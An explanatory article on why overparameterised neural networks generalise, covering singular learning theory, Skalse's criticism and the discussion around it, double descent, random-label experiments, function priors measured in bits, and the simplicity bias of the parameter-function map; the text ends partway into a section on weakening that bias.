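# Do neural networks share humanity's prior over the world, and what does singular learning theory say about it?

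## Why is it surprising that neural networks generalise?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. An input, such as the pixels of an image, passes through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The last layer gives an output, such as the label "cat". To train a network, people adjust the weights until the outputs match the known answers for a set of examples. The network generalises if it also gives right answers for examples it was not trained on. Large networks usually do, and researchers have disagreed for three decades about why. Some look for the explanation in singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of learning in models where many parameter settings give the same function. Others hold that networks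 succeed because they are inherently biased towards functions that match what people expect the world to be like.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the outputs move away from the right answers. At each step, gradient descent computes how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. In the common variant, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step uses a small random batch of examples. For tasks with discrete labels, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, distinguish the training error, which is the fraction of training examples that the network mislabels, from the true error, which is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example from the same source. Researchers can't compute the true error because they don't know the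 distribution that produces the examples, so they estimate it using the error on a test set of labelled examples kept out of training. This assumes that training and test examples come independently from one distribution. How the network behaves on inputs from a different distribution (out-of-distribution inputs) is a separate question.

Many successful networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than training examples, often many times more. According to statistical folklore, such a model is likely to overfit, capturing the accidents of the sample along with the pattern and so predicting badly. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) recall John von Neumann's joke that he could fit an elephant with four parameters, and the statistician Leo Breiman's 1995 question of why heavily parameterised networks do not overfit.

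A theorem from classical statistical learning theory supports the folklore. It concerns the capacity of a class of functions, which is roughly the class's flexibility in fitting arbitrary labels. If the capacity is finite, then with enough data the training error of every function in the class is probably close to its true error, whatever the data distribution. A class with less capacity needs less data. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that capacity is a property of the whole class and need not increase with the number of parameters. For example, the class of functions sin(αx) has a single parameter, α, but infinite capacity. The capacity of neural networks does grow with the number of weights, however, and the networks people use are so large that the theorem no longer gives a meaningful guarantee.

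### A network against a polynomial

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Joar Skalse, 2023) illustrates the puzzle by comparing a neural network with a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 500,000 has about 500,000 coefficients, so fitting it to 50,000 points leaves about 450,000 degrees of freedom. We should expect the fitted curve to pass through every point but predict very poorly between them. Yet a network with 500,000 weights, trained on 50,000 images from MNIST (a standard collection of handwritten digits), labels new digits well. Skalse adds that extra parameters typically improve the network but are likely to make the polynomial worse.

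A commenter under Skalse's post pointed out that this last claim needs correcting, because polynomials can show double descent, which Mikhail Belkin and colleagues made famous in 2019. As a model grows, its test error first falls, then climbs to a peak near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can just fit the training data perfectly. Beyond the threshold the test error falls again, sometimes below its first minimum. At the threshold only one function in the class fits the data, and it has to fit the noise as well. Past the threshold infinitely many functions fit, and the test error depends on the rule that picks one. A common rule takes the minimum-norm solution, whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, attributes the second descent mainly to variance, the sensitivity of the fit to the particular sample,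 which becomes very large near the threshold and can shrink again under a benign selection rule. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) works through an example with Legendre polynomials of degree 1 to 50 and the minimum-norm fit, in which the threshold comes at degree 20 and the test error descends again well beyond it.

Not every rule will do, however. Wein and Wojtowytsch (2026), in *The double descent and Runge phenomena in overparametrized polynomial interpolation*, worked through several. Their starting point is an old embarrassment of numerical analysis, the Runge phenomenon. Take equally spaced points on the smooth curve 1/(25x² + 1) between −1 and 1, and pass through them the one polynomial of just sufficient degree. As the number of points grows, the largest gap between polynomial and curve grows without limit, although the data contain no noise at all. Now allow far higher degrees and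 choose the smallest coefficients. The result depends on which building blocks the coefficients multiply:

- With Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family of oscillating curves, the minimum-norm fit approaches the zero function as the degree grows, while still touching every data point. The error comes down from its peak, but typically to a level worse than that of a flat line at the average.
- If one rescales the Chebyshev polynomials so that high degrees cost more, a proper double descent appears, at least for the curve 1/(36x² + 1).
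- With plain powers of x and the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, the fit comes close to the target between the points too, provided that the target's own power series has no negative coefficients and the data points meet certain conditions.

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that overparameterisation and double descent are not peculiar to neural networks. He fits a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty of the form Σ γʲwⱼ², where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is greater than 1, so that coefficients of higher powers are penalised more heavily. The polynomial describes both simple and complicated data reasonably well, and it can also fit pure noise. In a smaller comparison, a penalised polynomial of order 15 did as well as or better than unpenalised ones of order 2 and 15 at every sample size. A well-known 2006 textbook had used polynomials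 to teach that an intermediate order is best. Wilson attributes this result to treating all coefficients alike before seeing the data, which makes a high-order polynomial unlikely to produce sensible data.

So we can't conclude much from the number of parameters, and Skalse's comparison holds only in a weaker form. The big polynomial predicts well only if someone carefully chooses the building blocks and the penalty. People also choose a network's architecture, but the network can predict well without an explicit penalty for complicated functions.

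### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that training can reach complex functions as well as simple ones. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, and replaced all the training labels with random ones. Nothing in an image then predicts its label, so no learner can expect to beat 10 per cent on new images. They kept the architectures and the optimiser's settings the same. The table gives accuracies in per cent for networks trained without the usual aids against overfitting. Inception and AlexNet are image-recognition architectures, used here in small versions.

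| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 9.78 | 85.75 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82 | 9.86 | 76.07 |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 10.48 | 52.39 |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34 | 10.61 | 50.51 |

Zhang and colleagues found that training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. The convolutional networks also fitted images of random noise. On ImageNet, with more than a million training images and a thousand categories, a larger Inception network reproduced 95.20 per cent of the random labels. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were randomised, training error stayed at zero while test error rose steadily with the share randomised. They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights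 can produce any outputs on n inputs of d numbers each.

The network fitted the random labels with a training error close to zero, so training can reach functions that are not simple. In a variant that Skalse gives, the training images keep their true labels, the test images get random ones, and the network is trained on both sets together. This often succeeds, so the network can express functions that fit the real training data perfectly and are useless on the test set. Such functions are the overwhelming majority of those that fit the training data. With ten classes and 10,000 test images, there are 10^10,000 ways to label the test set, all compatible with a perfect fit on the training set, and only one of them is entirely right.

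Regularisers, the usual aids against overfitting, do not explain the success either. They include weight decay, which penalises large weights, and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Inception's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.05 per cent with both and 85.75 per cent with neither. On ImageNet, accuracy fell further without them, from 77.84 to 59.80 per cent, but random guessing would score only 0.1 per cent. A hidden preference for small norms is not a sufficient explanation either. For linear models, SGD started from zero does find the minimum-norm solution. But when Zhang and colleagues fitted such a model to MNIST after a better transformation of the images, the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390 while the test error halved.

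It is debatable how much of this was new. Researchers already knew that networks had very high capacity, and Mingard and colleagues find it more surprising that SGD reached the memorising solutions so easily. Sterkenburg and colleagues also point out that the classical theorems still hold. A guarantee that covers every possible distribution requires small capacity, but a learner without that guarantee may still do well on the distributions it is actually applied to. This shifts attention to which of the functions that fit the training data the learner tends to find.

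### From weights to functions

The parameter space W contains every possible setting w of the network's weights, and the function space F contains every function the network can compute. The parameter–function map M maps each w in W to the function M(w) in F. Many settings can give the same function. For example, in a toy network that computes a·max(0, bx), doubling a and halving b leaves the function unchanged. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one function over others that fit the training data equally well.

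Bayesian learning starts with a prior, a probability distribution φ(w) over the weights that does not depend on the data. To get the posterior, Bayes' rule multiplies φ(w) by the likelihood, the probability that w gives to the observed data, and rescales the result to sum to one. For a network, the prior may be the distribution from which a programmer draws the starting weights, so it need not be anyone's belief.

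A prior over weights induces a prior over functions. Mingard and colleagues define the function prior P(f) as the probability that randomly drawn weights compute f:

P(f) = Pr(M(w) = f), with w drawn from φ.

They identify a function by its labels on a finite set of inputs, which keeps these probabilities meaningful. Let S be the training set and consider only perfect fits, so that the likelihood P(S | f) is 1 if f gets every training label right and 0 otherwise. Bayes' rule then gives

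P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) for every f that fits S, and 0 for the rest,

where P(S) is the total prior probability of the functions that fit. The data strike out functions and do nothing else. Between any two survivors, the odds after training are the odds before it, so the whole inductive bias of a Bayesian learner lies in P(f), which depends on the prior over weights and on the map M. In one of the group's experiments a network learns a rule from seven binary inputs to one binary output. There are 128 possible inputs, of which 64 serve for training, and 2⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, functions fit those 64 perfectly. A learner that picks among them with equal probability does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs.

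The usual view is that P(f) should favour simple functions, and the usual measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f on a chosen universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. A table of a million alternating zeros and ones has a short program, while a table of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the table. No algorithm can compute K(f) in general, so experimenters use stand-ins such as the compressed size of f's table of outputs. K(f) also depends on the machine. Switching machines changes it by at most the length of a program that translates between them, and this limit is the same for all functions. The change is negligible for very complex functions, but it can reverse the order of two functions with short programs. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that whether an individual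 model is simple always depends on an encoding.

With a prior in hand, one can state a guarantee that ignores the size of the function class. Wilson builds his case on a bound of this kind. Fix a prior P over a countable set of functions before seeing n examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function h in the set satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

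Suppose that n is 50,000, δ is 0.01, and P(h) is one half to the power of h's length in bits. For a function that takes 5,000 bits to write down, the true error exceeds the training error by at most about 0.19. A typical random labelling of the 50,000 images in ten classes takes about 166,000 bits to write down, and for a function that memorises it the bound rises above 1 and so guarantees nothing. A learner that can choose any memorising function therefore still gets a guarantee if it finds a short function that fits, but whether a short function fits depends on the data.

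### Two questions under one name

In the discussion below Skalse's post, Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, separated two questions that people run together when they speak of the generalisation puzzle:

(i) How can any overparameterised model generalise well, given classical versions of Occam's razor that charge for every parameter?

(ii) Why do neural networks in particular, among all the overparameterised models one could build, generalise well in practice?

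Murfet had in mind rules such as the Bayesian information criterion, which adds a penalty of ½ log n per parameter when comparing models. He thought singular learning theory nearly resolved (i), apart from some open points about finite data and the difference between Bayesian learning and SGD. Skalse found (i) unmysterious anyway, because an ideal Bayesian would give some prior probability to every computable hypothesis and would then hardly care about the number of parameters. The double-descent results for polynomials and Wilson's bound also suggest that overparameterised models can generalise if they are suitably biased towards some of the functions that fit the data.

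Murfet conceded much more on (ii). He accepted that singular learning theory, as it stood in 2023, gave no deep reason why networks do well on the data sets that people regard as natural. He wrote that nobody understood what distinguishes networks from other models of the same mathematical type, or what "natural" means here. He had met people who believed that the theory had already answered (ii), and he accepted that some expository writing had encouraged them. An answer has to mention the data as well as the network, because the no-free-lunch theorems imply that every learner does equally badly when averaged over all possible target functions (the true rules behind the data).

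There are two candidate answers to (ii). The first is that networks generalise because their function prior matches ours, meaning that they give weight to the kinds of rule that people expect to meet in real problems. Skalse insists on this condition, arguing that we learn little from a theorem that guarantees a learner good results relative to its own implicit prior unless that prior also resembles the human one. The second is that the parameterisation favours simple functions. The map M gives simple functions far more of W than complicated ones, so P(f) falls roughly exponentially as K(f) grows, and most of the weight settings that fit the training data compute something simple. Skalse defends the second answer as the actual mechanism. He connects it to the first by assuming that the rules behind real-world data are more likely to have low Kolmogorov complexity than high, which he says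 mathematics cannot establish.

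## What would it mean for a network's bias to match the human prior?

If target functions were drawn at random from a Bayesian learner's own function prior P(f), no other method could predict better on average. This holds for any prior. For example, a prior that gives every labelling equal weight is ideal when coin tosses decide all the labels. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse criticises the theory's result on generalisation as a guarantee of this kind. He calls it "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand", because the learner does well relative to the prior implicit in the learner itself. He therefore also requires that prior to resemble the human one.

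Skalse's description of the theorem is a little loose. In *31*, a podcast episode (Filan, 2024), Murfet said that after n examples a Bayesian learner's expected error exceeds the lowest achievable error by about λ/n, where λ is the learning coefficient. λ is lower when the weights can vary more freely without spoiling the fit. The formula applies to each fixed truth that meets the theory's conditions, not just to an average over the truths that the prior makes likely. But λ depends on the truth as well as on the network. It could be low for bizarre targets and high for ordinary ones, and Skalse built a polynomial learner to show this. So his complaint still holds in a corrected form, which is that the theorem gives the rate at which a learner approaches a particular truth, but we need further information to know whether that rate is good for the truths we care about.

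One commenter under the post replied that the guarantee is already informative. They compared it to the law that a photon follows the locally fastest route through a medium, which is worth knowing even though that route need not be the simplest. Skalse answered that the theorem is non-trivial in that it takes many lines to prove, but that it reveals little about how actual networks behave. Another commenter said that a theory of deep learning should predict what networks do, so if they learn functions with low λ rather than functions with short programs, singular learning theory is the better theory.

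These replies are reasonable if the aim is to predict which function a network will learn, since we don't need the human prior for that. We do need some assumption about the targets to explain why that function is also right on new data. Murfet claimed only that the theory reduces this puzzle to the question of why networks trained on natural data have a low λ (and low values of two related quantities). Skalse agreed that the reduction is relevant and non-trivial, but thought that studying the parameter–function map would bring us much closer to a solution.

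### A network wider than the truth

One commenter argued that networks learn simple data more easily than complex data, assuming that narrow networks count as simple. Suppose we model data using a network with four hidden units. If a network with three hidden units generated the data, one of our units is spare. This gives the best weight settings extra degeneracy, meaning that the weights can move in more directions without changing the loss. If generating the data takes all four units, the weights don't have this extra freedom. So λ is lower when the data come from the narrower network, and the learner needs fewer examples to approximate that network.

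Skalse asked whether the argument just assumes that networks' inductive bias matches the human prior over the world. The commenter said no, because it assumes only that smaller networks better match the process that actually generates the data. Skalse replied that if we also assume networks give large weight to functions that small networks can describe, the commenter's assumption is equivalent to assuming that networks' inductive bias gives large weight to the actual process. He thought the extra assumption was not too difficult to justify.

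To test the equivalence, it helps to give the three statements names:

- World: a small network can describe the process that generates the data.
- Bias: networks give large weight to functions that small networks can describe.
- Fit: networks give large weight to the process that generates the data.

Skalse claims that World and Fit are equivalent if we grant Bias. World and Bias imply Fit, as long as Bias holds for each small-network function separately. A large total weight would not be enough, because there might be so many of these functions that each gets almost none. But Fit and Bias do not imply World, because networks might also give large weight to some functions that only large networks can describe, and the true process might be one of them. Full equivalence would require networks to give large weight only to functions that small networks can describe, and nobody in the exchange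 argued for this.

Skalse asked about the human prior, but World, Bias and Fit concern only networks and the process behind the data. To apply the argument to the human prior, we would have to assume that people expect the kind of process that actually occurs. If they are wrong about the world, a network can satisfy Fit and disagree with them. The commenter was therefore right that the argument assumes something about the world and nothing about people. But Skalse was right about the larger point that the mathematics doesn't establish the fit between network and target. Both his argument and the commenter's need an assumption about which targets occur.

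The human prior still matters when we ask whether to expect good results from a network on the next problem, because we have to average over the problems that might come up and can only weight them by our own beliefs. Whether a theorem should reassure us therefore depends on the human prior, even though the targets that actually come up determine whether the network succeeds.

### Three meanings of "our prior"

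Skalse's own usage shifts between these. In the post he writes of the prior that humans have about the problems they expect to face. But his assumption that simple rules are common in real-world data is about the world, which he supposes to follow something like the Solomonoff prior. This prior roughly halves a function's weight for each extra bit in its shortest program. He also concedes that he had loosely equated good priors with priors that favour low Kolmogorov complexity. "Our prior" can mean at least three things:

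- the human prior, which is the weight people give to different possibilities before they see data;
- the distribution of the world's processes, which is how often each kind of regularity occurs, whether or not anyone looks for it;
- the task distribution, which is how often different targets occur in the problems that people actually give to networks.

Sterkenburg and colleagues introduce machine learning with an example that shows the difference between what people expect and what is true. The task is to predict from a mango's colour and softness whether it is good. A shopper may expect good mangoes to be yellowish and fairly soft, and that expectation is part of the human prior. But which mangoes are good depends on how they ripen, and some varieties stay green when ripe, so the shopper may be wrong. The task itself exists because somebody guessed that colour and softness would be informative,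 and people don't build data sets around features they expect to be irrelevant.

This kind of selection can make the task distribution easier than the world at large. People may mostly pose problems they believe are solvable, and they may abandon data sets on which every method fails. Selection can also make the distribution harder, because people pose some tasks that rarely occur outside a laboratory, such as learning random labels.

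People's judgement also enters through the design of the learner. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that in classical theory, someone who favours a simple class of functions must also check informally that the class still fits what we believe, or are willing to assume, about the problem. Human expectations can similarly guide the choice of architecture. Skalse points out that fully connected and convolutional networks generalise in noticeably different ways, as they did on CIFAR-10. So there is no single "network prior" to compare with ours.

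Networks also do not favour everything that people find simple. In *All of Joar Skalse's Comments + Replies*, Skalse gives the identity function as a counterexample. It returns its input unchanged and has a very short program, but it is very difficult for a fully connected network to learn when the inputs and outputs are bit strings.

Another commenter under the 2023 post suggested that perhaps networks generalise so well because they are roughly Bayesian, and so are brains, since evolution rewards energy-efficient learning. But Bayes' rule only determines how a learner updates its prior, and two perfect Bayesians can start from entirely different priors. We need a way to measure how far apart two priors are.

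### Measuring the match in bits

A target function f labels N inputs without noise. A Bayesian learner receives the inputs one at a time. For each input, it assigns a probability to every possible label and is then given the true one. Its log loss at that step is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the true label. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0 bits, 1/2 gives 1 bit, and 1/4 gives 2 bits.

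Write P(Sᵢ) for the total prior probability of the functions that agree with f on the first i inputs. By Bayes' rule, the learner gives the i-th true label the probability P(Sᵢ)/P(Sᵢ₋₁). When we multiply these probabilities together, everything cancels except the two ends:

P(S₁)/P(S₀) × P(S₂)/P(S₁) × … × P(S_N)/P(S_{N−1}) = P(S_N)/P(S₀) = P(f).

The last step holds because every function fits before there are any data, so P(S₀) = 1, and only f fits at the end. The total log loss is therefore −log₂ P(f), whatever the order of the inputs.

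Now let the target vary, and let π(f) be the probability that f is the target. The average total loss is

Σ π(f) · (−log₂ P(f)) = H(π) + KL(π‖P).

The entropy of π, H(π) = −Σ π(f) log₂ π(f), is the loss that remains even for a learner whose prior is exactly π. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π‖P) = Σ π(f) log₂(π(f)/P(f)), is the extra loss, in bits, from starting with P instead of π. It is never negative and is zero only when P equals π. So a network's function prior P matches π well when KL(π‖P) is small, and we have to specify which π we mean.

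For example, there are 2⁸ = 256 functions from three bits to one bit, since each of the 8 inputs can be labeled 0 or 1. A uniform prior gives each function a probability of 1/256, so the total loss is 8 bits for every target. At each step, half of the functions that fit the labels seen so far label the next input 1 and half label it 0, so the learner never does better than chance, even on the last input. If the prior instead gives the target a weight of 1/4 and divides the other 3/4 equally among the remaining 255 functions, the total loss falls to 2 bits, as the table shows.

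| Input | Probability of the true label, uniform prior | Probability of the true label, target has weight 1/4 | Loss in bits, target has weight 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The total would be 2 bits however the prior divided the other 3/4. This total also limits how many mistakes the learner can make. Suppose the learner always guesses the label it considers more probable. When it is wrong, it gave the true label a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least 1 bit to the total. So a learner that gives the target a weight of 1/4 makes at most two mistakes on the eight inputs.

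The same measure shows how the three meanings of "our prior" can differ. Consider an invented learner that gives weight 1/4 to "copy" (the output is the first bit), 1/4 to "majority" (the output is 1 if at least two bits are 1), and divides the remaining 1/2 equally among the other 254 functions. One of these is "parity" (the output is 1 if the number of ones is odd), which gets a weight of 1/508, or about 9 bits. The distributions in the next table are also invented.

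| What π stands for | Copy | Majority | Parity | H(π) | KL(π‖P) | Average total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world's processes | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| People's expectations | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Tasks set by people fond of puzzles | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

The learner would do well on the world's processes and badly on the puzzles. People would forecast a loss of 4.3 bits, which would be wrong in both cases. A learner that copied people's expectations exactly would lose only 1.6 bits per target on the world's processes. But its loss would be infinite if the world then produced a fourth function, to which people had given zero weight.

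The calculation assumes a Bayesian learner and exact labels. In an earlier discussion, Skalse faced the objection that most problems we care about have continuous inputs. Turning them into finite sets loses information about which values are close together, so an almost correct output counts as wrong. A measure for such problems would have to specify how much error to tolerate.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

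Suppose all 256 functions are equally likely to be the target. The entropy of π is then 8 bits, so no prior can achieve an average loss below 8 bits. The uniform prior achieves exactly 8. The prior that gives one favourite function a weight of 1/4 has a loss of 2 bits when that function is the target and about 8.4 bits for each of the other 255. Its average loss is about 8.38 bits, slightly worse than the uniform prior's.

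If we instead count wrong guesses on unseen inputs, all learners do equally well on average. Suppose a learner has seen seven of the eight labels and must guess the last. Exactly two functions fit those seven labels, one for each value of the eighth, and they are equally likely. Any guess is therefore right half the time, whether it comes from a neural network, a polynomial or a human expert. The no-free-lunch theorems extend this result to learning problems in general, again averaging uniformly over targets and counting only inputs outside the training set. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that any learning algorithm must have an inductive bias.

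The uniform average in the theorems is a strong assumption rather than a neutral expression of ignorance, because it treats every label as an independent coin toss, so that the labels we have seen carry no information about the rest. Few people believe this about any problem they would give to a network. Under other distributions, some learners are better than others, as the second table shows. The theorems don't imply that each task needs its own bias, since one prior can serve many tasks if their targets have something in common. They also don't imply that a useful bias has to be a human one.

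No learner can learn every function quickly, because the weights in its prior sum to one. At most four functions can have a weight of 1/4 or more, and in general at most 2ᵏ functions can have a total loss of k bits or less. There are roughly 2^166,000 ways to label the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and at most 2^5,000 of them, or about 1 in 2^161,000, can have a total loss of 5,000 bits or less. A network that learns ordinary image labels quickly must therefore learn almost all other labellings slowly.

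However, the match doesn't have to be close. If a learner's prior gives half its weight to the targets that occur, in the right proportions, and half to functions that never occur, the mismatch adds only one bit to the total loss. Even a prior that makes every real target 2^1,000 times too improbable adds only 1,000 bits. Over 50,000 images, that averages 0.02 bits per label, compared with 3.32 bits for a blind guess among ten classes. Over 500 images, it would average 2 bits per label, and most of the advantage over guessing would be gone.

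Skalse restricts the puzzle to small amounts of data because, with enough examples, any sufficiently well-behaved learner generalises, whatever its bias. In singular learning theory, too, the prior over weights matters less as the data grow. Murfet told Filan that the prior contributes only a term that stays constant as the number of examples increases, though in his group's experiments on a small test network this term was large enough to matter.

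## Does the parameterisation itself favour simple functions?

We can estimate a real network's function prior P(f) by drawing its weights at random many times and counting how often each function appears. The network isn't trained, so any bias must come from the parameter–function map M and the distribution of the weights. Standard networks have a strong bias towards simple functions. Theory explains part of this bias, but less than it may first seem to.

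### Counting random networks

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, ran this experiment on a network with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one output bit. The units use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The procedure has four steps:

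1. Draw every weight at random from a fixed distribution, such as a Gaussian.
2. Feed the network all 128 possible inputs in a fixed order and write down its outputs. The resulting string of 128 bits identifies the function.
3. Repeat many millions of times. The share of draws that give a particular string estimates P(f).
4. Compute the complexity of each string and plot the frequencies against it.

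For step 4 they used Lempel–Ziv (LZ) complexity, which comes from a 1976 compression algorithm. The algorithm reads the string and adds a word to a dictionary whenever it meets a new pattern, so a repetitive string needs few words. The complexity is the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards, multiplied by the logarithm of the string's length.

There are 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38, and the network can express almost all of them. In 10^8 draws, some functions came up repeatedly, and all of these had low LZ complexity. If all functions were equally likely, that many draws would practically never give the same function twice. Valle Pérez and colleagues also ranked the functions by frequency, using up to 10^10 draws. The function at rank r had a probability of about 1/(88.7r), a pattern called Zipf's law. The number 88.7 is the natural logarithm of the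 number of functions, not a fitted value. By this formula, the most frequent function takes up about 1.1 per cent of the prior. If the law holds at every rank, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, although 10^10 draws can only show the first eight or so.

Changing the distribution of the weights had very little effect on this curve. The result also doesn't depend much on the choice of LZ complexity as the measure, which has the defect of varying with the order of the inputs. Frequency correlated with the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function too, and with measures of how easily a change in the input flips the output.

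It matters that the network can express nearly every function, because a model that can't may look biased for that reason alone. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) reports such an artificial bias in some models built from quantum circuits, and any bias seemed to shrink further in a fully expressive version.

Part of the preference for simple functions has been proved for very simple networks. A perceptron is a single unit that outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, showed that if a perceptron has no constant term and random weights, every possible number of ones in its output table is equally likely. Only one function has no ones, while a great many have ones in about half the places and must share the same total probability.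 Each lopsided function, with mostly zeros or mostly ones, is therefore much more likely than a typical balanced one, and very lopsided functions are simple. They also proved that in infinitely wide networks the preference for lopsided functions grows with the number of ReLU layers. Simplicity matters among balanced functions too, as the string 0101…, which just copies the last input bit, was much more common than the average balanced function.

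### Why a frequent function has to be simple

*Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) gives a general argument that links probability to complexity. We can apply it to a neural network by rounding the weights to a finite grid.

A program can go through every weight setting, work out the function that setting computes, and tally the results to list all the functions with their probabilities P(f). Its only inputs are a description of M and the size of the grid.

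Next, we give every function on the list a codeword, with shorter codewords for more probable functions. A standard method, the Shannon–Fano–Elias code, gives f a codeword of about 1 + log₂(1/P(f)) bits. For example, a function that takes up a thousandth of the weight settings gets a codeword of about 11 bits.

The tallying program and the codeword together pick out f. The shortest program for f can't be longer than this one, so

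K(f | M) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + c,

where K(f | M) is the length of the shortest program that computes f when M and the grid size are already given, and c does not depend on f. Rearranging gives

P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f | M) + c).

If M itself has a short description compared with f, having it in advance saves little, and K(f | M) is close to K(f). This holds for ordinary networks. The instructions "read the weights, fill in the layers, evaluate every input" get longer only logarithmically as the number n of input bits grows, but a typical function takes 2ⁿ bits to write down. The last step replaces K(f) by a computable stand-in and adds two constants to absorb the errors:

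P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

This final form is a well-motivated guess, as Dingle and colleagues acknowledge. They estimate a by dividing the logarithm of the number of outputs by the largest complexity, which usually gives a value between 0.1 and 10. The map must also be nonlinear and have many outputs, with far more inputs than outputs. It must not produce mainly pseudorandom strings, because a compression algorithm would assign them a high complexity even though they are simple.

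### What the bound leaves open

The bound is only an upper limit, so it rules out frequent complex functions but does not imply that any simple function is frequent. Even a uniform prior satisfies it, because each function on seven bits then has a probability of 2^−128, and no such function takes much more than 128 bits to describe. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the argument, which describes the form any bias would take, does not prove that a map is biased.

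The bound is not specific to neural networks. Dingle and colleagues found the same pattern in a model of how RNA molecules fold, in equations for a cell's daily rhythm, in a model of financial trading and in a set of rules for drawing plants. A map built from a random 32 × 32 matrix was an exception. More than half of its inputs led to fewer than 0.1 per cent of its outputs, but these frequent outputs were not especially simple, because the matrix itself was complex. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* still treats it as an open question which systems will show simplicity bias.

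The bound also covers polynomials. A classifier that outputs 1 wherever a polynomial is positive has a short description, and it even has a kind of simplicity bias. If the coefficients are of similar size, the high powers hardly matter in the middle of the interval from −1 to 1, since the twentieth power of 1/2 is less than a millionth. So a random polynomial of degree 500,000 behaves there much like one of degree 20, and it can wiggle rapidly only near the ends. But a very short program can also generate labels that alternate between 0 and 1 across hundreds of equally spaced points, and random coefficients will almost never produce those labels.

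A network and a polynomial can therefore satisfy the same bound but generalise very differently, as in the comparison Skalse used to pose the puzzle. We still need to explain why networks give high probability to so many of the useful simple functions.

*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2020) examines simple outputs that are rare. Two RNA shapes of 15 letters had the same measured complexity, but one was about 560 times as probable as the other. The rarer shape needs several isolated bonds, which RNA does not form easily. In general, a simple but rare output is a pattern that the map is bad at producing. The paper also shows that, ignoring a constant factor, the outputs at least Δ bits below the upper bound have a combined probability of at most 2^(−Δ+1), which is about 1 in 500 for Δ = 10. A random draw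 therefore usually lands near the bound, but any particular function we care about may still lie far below it.

To find out whether useful functions do well, we can look at P(S), the total prior probability of the functions that fit a training set S. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated it for image data, using the mathematical limit that random networks approach as their layers become infinitely wide. They then put it into a guarantee for a learner that samples from the posterior P(f | S). With probability at least 1 − δ, its expected true error ε satisfies

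−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1),

where m is the number of training examples. The table shows their results for a convolutional network with 10,000 training images, whose classes they merged into two groups. The last column works backwards from the guarantee to −log₂ P(S) per label. Under a uniform prior this would be 1 bit.

| Data | Actual error, per cent | Guaranteed maximum, per cent | Bits per label |
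|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 2.3 | 13.4 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 7.1 | 17.5 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 32.0 | 48.5 | 0.96 |

So the prior fits the digits very well. For CIFAR-10 it saves only about 4 per cent of the bits, but over 10,000 labels this still makes the true labels more than 2^400 times as probable as under a uniform prior. When Valle Pérez and colleagues randomised a growing share of the labels, P(S) fell by many orders of magnitude. The prior therefore favours real image labels over random ones, but much more strongly on some datasets than on others. These results don't establish whether gradient descent behaves like the sampler in the guarantee.

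### Weakening the bias on purpose

Networks might have a simplicity bias but generalise well for some other reason. To test this, one has to change the bias and see whether generalisation changes too. Mingard and colleagues found a way to do this with networks that use tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, instead of ReLU.

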